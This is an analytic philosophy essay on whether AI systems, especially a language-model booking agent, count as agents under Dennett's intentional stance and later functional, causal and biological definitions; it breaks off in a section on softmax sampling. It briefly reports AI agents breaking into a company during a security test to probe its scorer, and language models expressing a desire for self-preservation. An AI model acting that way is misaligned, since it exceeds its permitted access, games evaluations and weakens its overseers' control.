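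By 1981 Dennett was making the much stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. Believing that the slow train is cheaper, for example, means being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay about the paper, notes that Dennett considered the paper the "flagship expression" of his position.

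Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room to answer the objection that the definition covers everything. If we suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs to fit, so the stance gave us no new power to predict.

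A thermostat is a closer case. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough, but an engineer can predict this just as easily from the mechanism. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) report in *Agents and Devices* that Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, citing his later survey *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). They suggest that it is borderline because its two descriptions are about equally simple: "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting".

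Dennett accepts that a thermostat has no concept of heat. The same control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it can believe that something or other is too low. Suppose we give it a camera that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more we add, the fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and the more definite its beliefs about heat and this room become. Dennett thinks that real belief doesn't begin at any particular point in this series, and that human beings are much further along it.

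The booking program scores much higher than the thermostat on this measure. If someone secretly connected its purchase tool to a theatre's box office, a simple controller would keep buying, while the program might read the word "matinee" in the confirmation and stop. But the program is connected to trains only through text, and critics say that text has only derived intentionality, the meaning its readers give it.

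In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tries to explain what makes a belief real if it isn't a particular object in the head. He considers a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing the dots one at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white stripes with a few stray dots, a shorter message can describe the stripes and list the exceptions. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

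Dennett applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and any other cell will be off. People have proved that a big enough arrangement of cells could work as a general-purpose computer, so such an arrangement could play chess. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out its best move. The second method takes far less calculation, but it is sometimes wrong because the chess program may play badly. The rule leaves nothing to chance, so this chess player is a determined cause, but by Dennett's definition it can still have beliefs and goals.

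### Whether belief depends on the observer

Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, objected that this makes belief depend on the observer. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles. They would have no need to think of us as having beliefs, just as engineers have no need to think of thermostats that way. If belief is only a useful assumption, then apparently we have beliefs from our point of view but not from theirs.

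Dennett replies that observers can choose which stance to take, but not how well it works. Suppose a Martian predicts every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. The broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. If the Martian doesn't see this, he has missed a real pattern.

Dennett then imagines the Martian and a human competing to make a prediction. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen and says that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human, who is listening, predicts that a car will arrive within an hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house, so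 the human's success would look like magic to him.

This is a good answer to Nozick, but it doesn't show that there is only one pattern to find. Dennett concedes this in 1991 with an example of two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of what she will do. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can improve his account by studying his mistakes. They might even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett says there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the disagreement look too harmless, since his two interpreters make different predictions.

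The same could be true of the booking program. One observer says it wants to save the user money, and another says it wants to buy whatever a careful assistant would buy. They would predict the same ticket on most days, and if neither predicted better on the remaining days, Dennett would not insist that one of them was right. Usually, though, a tester can create a case where their predictions differ, for example by offering a very cheap ticket with four changes of train.

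Some critics think a belief must be more than a pattern. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, complains that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the intentional level relates to more physical levels. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program should be able to do the interpreting. An interpretation of the booking program that needed a new rule for every purchase would fail this test.

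### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would talk like a person but do very little internal processing. Its programmers write out every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever the person at the keyboard types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. We could predict its answers very well by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but Block thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster.

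Nobody could build this machine. If there were only ten sensible things to say at each of a hundred turns, the table would need 10^100 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett argues in *True Believers* that making a real system a little more versatile tends to make its internal design vastly more complicated, so a brain of limited size that copes with almost anything must represent things in some compact, reusable way. He concludes that his apparently shallow test severely limits what a real believer could be like inside.

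Block can answer, rightly I think, that the machine only has to be possible. Dennett's claim is about what believing is, not only about which of the things around us do it, so one possible exception would refute it. A defender of Dennett can point out that the machine can't reply once the hour is up and has no information about events since its programmers finished work. But a longer table would fix the first problem, and a person locked in a room without news has the second too.

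Block's example threatens Dennett's test much less when the test is applied to actual programs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of only twenty tokens, so a model with a trillion weights can't store a separate reply to each. It could still have memorised replies to the most common requests and use crude rules for the rest. To rule this out, a tester should use unusual combinations of facts, such as a cheap ticket that leads to an expensive hotel stay.

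### Whether usefulness is enough

Successfully predicting what a program will do by attributing beliefs to it doesn't seem to show that it has beliefs, since a false description can predict well. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. This was useful advice for protecting a water pump, but hardly anyone thinks lightning wants things. Navigators can likewise steer by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns round the earth.

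Dennett says that the intentional stance works at least a little even for lightning, and that lightning differs from people in how much we would lose by giving the stance up. He refuses to sort his cases into real beliefs and convenient fictions. He also thinks that a good intentional description identifies causes. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York would come to believe that there was a free lunch. Changing the colour of the lettering would affect the size of the crowd much less than changing what the sign meant to passers-by.

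This still leaves open what produces the pattern. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, rather like sentences. Paul Churchland, also a philosopher, expected neuroscience to find a better description of people and make talk of belief obsolete. Dennett thought both views went beyond the evidence. He had no doubt that there is a pattern in what people do, but he considered it an open question whether anything in the brain resembles it.

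Jonathan Bennett's point about animals that find food in many different ways suggests a further requirement, which he calls the unity condition. Talk of goals should group together cases that no single mechanism explains. A thermostat wouldn't meet this condition, because it turns on the boiler by the same mechanism every time.

List also begins with explanatory success, but he treats it only as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. If the best explanation of a system's behaviour has to mention its goals and beliefs, we have good reason to think that it has them, just as the success of chemistry gives us good reason to believe in atoms.

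The difference matters when we learn more about how a system works. Suppose an engineer discovers that a clerk in a distant office has been making all the booking program's purchases by hand. We could still predict those purchases well by taking the intentional stance. On List's view, we had evidence that the program was an agent, and the discovery overturns it. Dennett would probably have to say that the system we were predicting had included the clerk all along. This is reasonable, but it means looking inside to find out what the system was. List's version allows for such inspection from the start, so I find it safer to use with unfamiliar machines.

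### When people take the stance

People use the intentional stance so readily that their use of it is weak evidence about the thing they are describing. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from one another. The shapes had no goals, and the film-makers had arranged every movement.

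People are more divided over how to explain what robots do. In 2019, Serena Marchesi and colleagues tested just over a hundred people using 35 picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of the robot's actions and one that mentioned its mental states. On a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), the average was about 41, slightly towards the mechanical side, but participants preferred the mental explanation for some stories.

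In a survey published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. About two-thirds thought it might have some degree of conscious experience, and those who used it more often tended to attribute more experience to it. Whether ChatGPT is conscious is a different question from whether attributing beliefs and goals to it helps us predict its behavior, since Dennett's stance doesn't require consciousness.

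None of these results is evidence of agency, even by Dennett's standard, which is whether the intentional stance predicts successfully. Using ChatGPT every day doesn't give it more of a mind. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett points out that astrology also has many believers, but that people have got rich only by selling its predictions, not by betting on them. A more relevant experiment would test whether people who describe a chatbot in terms of beliefs and goals are better than others at predicting what it does next.

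Investigators of AI incidents also attribute motives. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a security test. It said the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. This attribution can at least be checked, because an agent looking for the answers would probably open different files from one trying to understand the scorer.

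### A Bayesian test for agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues replaced the observer's impression with a calculation. In their experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compare two descriptions of its path: the triangle is a device that reacts to whatever is in front of it, or it is an agent trying to reach a balloon. They leave out the design stance.

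In the device description, the triangle has a habitual response to each situation. A situation consists of the triangle's last move and what is in the next cell, which could be a wall, a balloon of one of the four colours, or nothing, so there are 24 possible situations. The observer must learn the habits from the path. The first time a situation comes up, each of the four moves gets a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time the situation recurs, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. Multiplying the probabilities of all the moves gives the probability of the whole path.

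For the agent description, the observer works out which moves lie on the quickest route to each balloon. The agent usually makes a move that lies on the quickest route to its goal, but sometimes makes a mistake. The observer doesn't know which balloon is the goal or how often the agent makes mistakes, so the calculation averages over the four balloons and every possible error rate.

Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the observer's prior opinion. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds, so the final odds are the ratio of the two probabilities. They report each probability as a negative natural logarithm, so a lower number means a better fit. If the two numbers differ by *d*, the odds are *e*ᵈ to 1 in favour of the lower one.

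| Path | Device | Agent | Difference | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 19.47 | About 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 11.49 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 2.47 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

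The clumsy route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. It is longer, and the balloon is hard to reach, so a device is unlikely to end up there by habit.

We can also apply Dennett's test for a real pattern to the figures in the table, which convert to bits when divided by 0.693. Recording which of four moves the triangle made takes two bits, so listing the 25 moves of the circling path takes 50. The device description of that path takes about 26 bits and the agent description about 54, which is longer than the list. The path therefore contains a pattern of reactions but no pattern of seeking one of the four balloons. Listing the 100 random moves takes 200 bits and both descriptions take slightly more, so the odds of 12 to 1 for a device only mean that the device description is the less bad of the two.

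The odds depend on what the observer assumed beforehand. Someone who thought that only one such triangle in a thousand was an agent would find an agent and a device about equally likely after watching it go straight to a balloon. The odds depend even more on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another experiment, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns towards another. The odds are about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device if agents can have only one goal, but about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent if agents can occasionally change their goals.

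The observer's computing power matters too. With enough of it, she could treat "find the quickest route to the magenta balloon" as another set of instructions for a device. The device description would then be worse than the agent description by at most a fixed amount, however long she watched. Nozick's Martians would be in roughly this position.

Orseau and colleagues give the informal example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It reacts to the board without searching ahead, but describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. The same reasoning would favour an intentional description of a language-model agent that books trains. But the short description is useful only to someone who already knows how to find good moves or cheap tickets, and a fair comparison should count that knowledge as part of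 the description. Orseau and colleagues recognise a similar problem when they consider devices that are penalised for computing time. The agent description isn't penalised for its planning, so they suggest giving it a handicap.

### Finding a goal for any behaviour

The triangle could have only four goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let the observer suppose any goal and any beliefs. They describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. The observer imagines an environment that the system believes it is in, and an event in that environment that counts as success. These beliefs and this goal are permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once.

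They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a goal and a set of beliefs can single out a system's behaviour as the only best one if, and only if, the behaviour is deterministic. Randomising between two courses of action can't be the only best policy, because at least one of the two would do just as well on its own. An observer can always suppose that a deterministic system, such as the circling triangle, believes it must do exactly what it does or lose every chance of success.

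The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), concludes that its results cast doubt on whether the method Orseau and colleagues propose can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. The results also remove one reason for thinking that a deterministic program couldn't have goals. With the random draw switched off, some goal always fits the booking program's behaviour perfectly, but the same is true of a falling stone.

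Even if we attribute a sensible goal to the program, we can't be certain what it believes. Suppose it has requested the last cheap seat and can't find out whether the request went through, though such requests succeed nine times out of ten. It then starts looking for another cheap seat. We could say that it believes the request failed, or equally well that it believes the request probably succeeded but that what it does now matters only if the request failed. McGregor and colleagues show that both kinds of interpretation are generally available for a system that acts in the best way for its goal.

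They acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet provide a way to judge which interpretations are better, and that it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer involves limits on memory and computing power. Dennett's requirement that a description be shorter than the data would already exclude many of the contrived goals, since stating them takes as long as listing the behaviour. But it wouldn't exclude "It wants to go in circles", which is about as short as the device description of the circling triangle, so the triangle is a borderline case, like the thermostat.

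The Bayesian test can therefore still be useful, but the theorem shows how much its result depends on the list of goals. Before seeing what the booking program buys, a tester should write down the goal she has in mind, such as the lowest total cost with an arrival before one o'clock, and a rival, such as buying the first train on the list. She should then compare how well the two predict the program's purchases on unfamiliar journeys. If she revises the goal after each purchase, she will always find one that fits.

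## Functional definitions of an agent

Suppose a tester writes down a goal in advance, and it correctly predicts what the booking program buys for a long series of unfamiliar journeys. Dennett would say that the program has that goal. On a functional account, the program must also have internal states that play the roles of a goal and a belief. It doesn't matter whether those states are made up of neurons or numbers.

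In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) uses a definition by List and the philosopher Philip Pettit as her example. It says that an agent has representational states, which depict how things are around it, and motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be. The agent can also process the two together and intervene when the world doesn't match the specification. Dai thinks a capable language model could qualify, because its weights and the numbers it computes from the current text represent things, the user's prompt and the later stages of training provide its motivation, and it acts by producing text.

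The parts of a system are easy to match to the words of a definition like this, so we need conditions that a system could fail. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* borrows some from the philosophers Newen and Starzak. They hold that a belief must be separate enough from any one desire to combine with other desires, and that the system must adjust it when new evidence arrives. If the program believes that the slow train costs £35, the same state should help it buy that train for someone who wants to save money, avoid it for someone who has to use up a travel budget, and tell an accountant the fare. Block's lookup table passes Dennett's test but fails this one, because it could give the right reply in all three cases without using a shared record of the fare.

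### Three conditions at a chosen level

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders wanted a definition of an agent that avoids arguments about minds altogether. They propose three conditions:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An ordinary thermostat is interactive, but it changes only when the temperature or the setting does, and always by the same rule.

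Floridi and Sanders apply the conditions at a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer has chosen to describe, and that choice can change whether a system counts as an agent. Suppose a user tells the booking program on Monday that her employer pays only for fast trains. The program saves a note, and on Friday it books a fast train without a reminder. The user sees a program that has changed its rule for choosing trains, while its developer sees unchanged weights processing a text that is one sentence longer.

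*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, separates these two views and describes an artificial agent by the table that controls it. It argues that if the agent can't modify its table, someone at the designer's level can tell it apart from a human being. The paper concludes that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. A model's fixed weights are a table the model can't modify. But at a fine enough level, a human brain also follows laws that never change, and nobody infers from this that people can't adapt. Anyone who prefers the designer's level for programs needs to explain why a new connection in a brain counts as a change to its rules but a new sentence in a program's notes does not.

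### Learning from the consequences of outputs

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Dretske's idea that learning can give an internal state its effect on behaviour because of what the state indicates. He thinks this condition is too weak to define agency, because systems that pursue no goals can meet it. One example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, a pattern of activity in AlexNet came to accompany pictures of pandas, and the training connected that pattern to the label "panda" for that reason. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it pursues no goal and, like a heart, has a function without being an agent.

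On Butlin's account, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, at least some of its outputs depend on which inputs it receives, and they do so because of a process that includes learning. Second, that process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and that the process works to promote a specific kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

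Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, meets the second condition. Suppose a simple booking program takes two actions, searching the timetable and then buying the slow ticket, and only the purchase earns a reward, of 1. In the method called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action. After each action, it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

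R is the reward the program has just received, Q(s, a) is its old estimate for the action it took, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action now available. The factor γ, say 0.9, makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the program corrects each one by half the error. On the first attempt, the error for searching is 0 and the error for buying is 1, so the estimate for buying rises to 0.5. On the second attempt, the error for searching is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225. Searching earns no reward itself, but its estimate rises because it leads to buying, which does.

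AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Butlin says the same about a language model that has only learned to predict text. In training, its guess at one word doesn't change the words that follow, so it can't learn to produce a word because of what that word will make possible. Training by reward is different, even though developers often grade a whole attempt at a task instead of each step. Butlin also counts a method that only averages the total reward that followed each action, so a booking agent that learned from grades on complete bookings should qualify.

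On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to act as it does. A trained program therefore remains an agent after its developers freeze the weights, and two programs can behave alike even though only one is an agent. For example, a developer might record a thousand ticket bookings by a program that learned from rewards, then train a second model only to predict those records. The second model may buy the same tickets, but on Butlin's account it is not an agent, because its training did not depend on what each output led to.

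Many people will object, as they do to Dretske, that history shouldn't matter if the two programs now work in the same way. Butlin accepts the consequence even for people. He thinks a perfect replica of an adult, assembled by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. He argues that if we considered only what happens at the moment of choice, it would be hard to distinguish AlexNet from a program that learned to play Atari games by reward, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. This is a good reply about AlexNet, but it is less convincing about the copied booking program, which might compare fares and journey times internally just as the original does.

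### Agency in degrees

Dung describes a system's agency along five dimensions rather than looking for a single dividing line. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also recommends thinking in several dimensions instead of seeking one canonical definition.

Goal-directedness is the most basic of Dung's five dimensions of agency. In its minimal form, a system aims, in Dennett's sense, for certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them after a disturbance. A chess program has goals in this sense, but a pocket calculator does not. In the higher form, the system represents the value of outcomes separately from what its actions lead to, and uses both to work out which action is best. Psychologists test animals for this by making a food unpleasant after the animal has learned to work for it, because an animal that acts only from habit will keep working for the food.

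For Dung, a system is autonomous if it can start its own behaviour, and more autonomous if it relies on what it has learned instead of what its designer built in. It has efficacy if it affects the world without anyone else stepping in. It can plan to the extent that its decisions depend on one another over a long period, provided that it learned to value some things as means to others. Finally, it has what he calls intentionality if it acts for reasons, which takes more than having beliefs. Dung proposes that it is enough if the system can also reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them.

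Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. Among systems that have it, he ranks one above another only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. By this ranking, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has less agency than other people because she lacks efficacy. It is doubtful whether a thermostat has a goal, because citing one adds so little to a description of its mechanism. Yet it seems to do better on autonomy and efficacy than a chatbot that waits for a question and returns only text, since the thermostat needs no prompt and heats a room without help.

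Timaite and Castelle would reject the whole exercise. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who says agency is not a quantity anyone can measure, and they call the claim that AI systems have "increasing agency" nonsensical. Dung can reply that he offers a profile and not a single quantity, but this doesn't answer their deeper complaint that agency isn't a property of individuals. Still, how many steps ahead a program plans doesn't depend on who is watching it. If Timaite and Castelle are right, we should call this planning something other than agency, but we would still need to measure it.

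### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes. They contrast an agent with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. They object that Orseau's test may count the rock as an agent because the test considers only what a system actually does.

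Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse can head either way, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it heads for only three times in four and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The causal graph is short:

mouse's choice → mouse's position → whether it gets the cheese

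If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter can change either of the later links and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

| Change | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | Right |
| The cheese is now on the left nine times in ten | 30% | 70% | Left |
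| The ice now sends the mouse the wrong way three times in four | 30% | 70% | Left |

If the mouse switches to the left in both cases, its rule for choosing depends on how the later parts of the graph work. Kenton and colleagues represent this dependence by adding an arrow to the graph from each later mechanism to the mouse's rule. Ordinary physical laws don't depend on later mechanisms in this way. Altitude, for example, affects temperature in the same way from one country to another, regardless of what the temperature goes on to affect.

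In a further experiment, the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake, since nothing further along the graph explains why it responds to where the cheese is. It stops responding to the cheese's location too if its choice no longer affects where it goes. The experimenter can then label the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal.

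*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that a causal graph can represent Dennett's physical stance, and that a diagram with labelled decisions and goals can represent his intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for using experiments to get from the causal graph to the labelled diagram. They prove that it finds the right labels only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best choice and that no two agents have the same goal. When a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure wrongly treats all their decisions as those of one agent, so it could not distinguish a user from a booking program with exactly the same goal.

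We can apply the basic test to the booking program. Suppose a fault on the railway's website swaps the tickets, so that requesting the slow train buys the fast one and vice versa, and a notice on the site explains this. A program trying to save money should now request the fast train. For a thermostat, the equivalent change is replacing the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still turns the cooler on as the room gets colder, so Kenton and colleagues say that it is not an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler.

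Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that, for most systems trained by reward, the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally isn't, because it can't adapt once its weights are frozen. It isn't obvious that this applies to a language-model agent. If the booking program reads the notice and swaps its requests, it has adapted without changing its weights. A critic could say that its policy was always to swap requests after reading such a notice, and that the notice was just another observation. But the same is true of a person who reads it, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because we can tell them in words that their actions have different effects. They accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the graph includes, and that a coarser or finer choice may affect whether the method finds an agent at all.

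### The biological account

All four definitions could in principle apply to a machine that nobody would call alive. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a stricter definition in 2009. First, an agent must be an individual that sets itself apart from its surroundings by its own activity. Second, it must be a source of its interactions with its surroundings, unlike a leaf blown by the wind. Third, it must regulate those interactions by norms that arise from its own organisation.

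A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its chemical processes build the membrane that holds them together, and it propels itself. Sugar is good for it because without food those processes would stop and the bacterium would cease to exist. This is true whether or not anyone interprets the bacterium or assigns it a goal.

A language model answering a question does not meet the first or third condition. Engineers maintain the computers it runs on, and its weights stay the same whether its answer is good or bad. Recommending the wrong train is bad for the user but not for the model. A language-model agent does better on the second condition, because during a long task it decides when to search, when to wait and when to ask for help. But this activity still doesn't produce or maintain the agent. *Agency from a causal perspective* observes that current language models express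 a desire for self-preservation, but expressing that desire doesn't keep them going.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI systems have genuine agency. One of their reasons is that these systems work within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. This different objection concerns where goals come from, and a program could avoid it without maintaining itself.

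The biological account explains better than its rivals why anything should matter to an agent, but it is harder to see why only self-maintenance could make things matter. Someone in intensive care may depend on machines and nurses to keep her alive, but she still acts for a goal when she writes a letter. A defender can answer that her cells still maintain themselves. But a program that earned commission on its bookings, used the money to rent its own server, and stopped running when the money ran out would also have something at stake, although it would not build its own parts as a bacterium does. Dung thinks a definition should leave room for artificial agents and for groups such as companies, and should not rule out a machine that is functionally identical to a human being. The biological account doesn't rule out machines as such, but it implies that a machine could behave exactly as we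 do and not be an agent.

### Four cases

The chess program in the table below uses rules that a programmer wrote. The language model answers one question without tools. The language-model agent spends several hours arranging a journey with many connections, and can search, buy tickets and keep notes.

| | Thermostat | Fixed chess program | Language model answering one question | Language-model agent on a long task |
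|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | No, its rule never changes | No, its rule never changes | No, a single answer shows no change of rule | Yes at the user's level, no at the designer's |
| Butlin | No, it has not learned | No, it plans but has not learned | No if it learned only to predict text, probably yes if it learned from grades on whole answers | Yes if it learned from grades on whole tasks, no if it only learned to copy records |
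| Dung | Doubtful, as a goal adds little to the description | Yes, but with no learned planning | Yes, but it waits for a prompt and affects nothing directly | Yes, with more efficacy and planning |
| Kenton and colleagues | Only together with its designers | Only together with its designers | Yes if it changes its answer on learning that the answer will have a different effect | Yes if it changes its actions on learning that they have different effects |
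| Barandiaran and colleagues | No, it does not maintain itself | No, it does not maintain itself | No, it does not maintain itself | No, it does not maintain itself |

The definitions differ on whether a chess program is an agent. Butlin thinks a planner whose programmer supplied its model of the world has too little independence to be an agent, even if it looks ten moves ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) would probably count the program as an agent, because it proposes that the essential property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, and this is most of what a chess program does. The program fails the test in *Discovering Agents* because it would go on protecting its queen if someone changed the rules so that the player who lost all their pieces won.

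Butlin's verdict on a language model depends on its training, which the user can't observe, and not on whether it is answering one question or spending hours on a task. The causal test does not depend on training, but someone has to run it. A user could tell the model that her screen swaps the words "yes" and "no", then ask it a question and see whether it writes the opposite of the answer it would otherwise give. The two definitions can also classify the same program differently. The booking program that learned only from another program's records is not an agent by Butlin's definition, but it might pass the causal test by reading the railway's notice and swapping its requests correctly.

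The language-model agent qualifies, at least conditionally, under three of the four functional definitions, partly because developers have added the parts that language models lacked. Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, the answer depends on the level of abstraction. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require that a system's history, abilities and surroundings always influence its actions and goals, and that its actions and goals influence them in turn. They concluded that the best language models of the time were not yet agents, and suggested combining an existing architecture for language-model agents with Coscientist, an existing system with specialised modules. The booking program combines a model with memory and tools, so it is a better candidate than the models they assessed, though it would also have to form its own goals.

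### What the definitions leave out

Aquinas's sheep would count as an agent under most of these definitions. It pursues grass, learns from experience, and would look elsewhere if the usual path stopped leading to pasture. But Aquinas denied that it judges freely, because it can't ask whether its reason for acting is a good one. A system can therefore meet these definitions without being a rational cause. It also need not be a free cause, since none of the definitions requires that it be able to do otherwise when everything needed for its action is in place.

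Some philosophers think this makes the definitions too weak. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier wants AI researchers to reserve the word "agent" for something that things can be "up to", a phrase that recalls Aristotle. Dai contrasts the functional view with one she takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which an agent actively makes decisions according to its own desires. She says this view excludes AI, and that we should treat an AI system's ethically significant behaviour as the outcome of political processes among people.

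A functionalist can reply that the definitions were not meant to capture everything about human action. Butlin says that he is looking for the most basic distinction between agents and everything else, and that people's plans, emotions and reflections on their motives are further features. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, similarly reports that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. A functionalist can then add the missing features one at a time. Reflecting on a reason is itself something a system does. For example, one state could represent the low fare as the reason for a choice, and another process could assess that reason and overrule it.

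Functionalists disagree about how much they need to add. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that a system that learns by reward and uses a model of its environment to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. Dung replies that such a system has only the higher form of goal-directedness, and that acting for reasons may also require it to represent its reasons as reasons. Aquinas would agree with Dung, although he believed that only an immaterial intellect can reflect in this way. The functionalist can ask what an immaterial intellect would do that a system with the right states could not.

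This reply works less well for a free cause. Two systems could have states with the same functions and differ only in that one is deterministic and the other leaves some outcomes open. A description of what the states do would not distinguish the two systems. Functionalists must therefore say either that such openness doesn't matter for freedom, as compatibilists do, or that a system can have alternatives at the level of its goals and beliefs even if its physical parts allow only one outcome.

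## Choice and alternatives in a deterministic program

To show that the booking program has alternatives, a functionalist might first point to the random draw between tokens. Given the same request and prices, the program may buy a different ticket on a second run. Whether that makes it a chooser depends on how the draw works.

### From scores to a ticket

Suppose the model is about to name one of three options, each with a single token. It gives the slow train a score of 2, the fast train 1 and the message to the user 0. The software converts these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. It divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each result, and divides each power by their sum. At a temperature of 1, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The slow train's probability is therefore 7.39/11.11, or about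 0.67.

| Temperature | Slow train | Fast train | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

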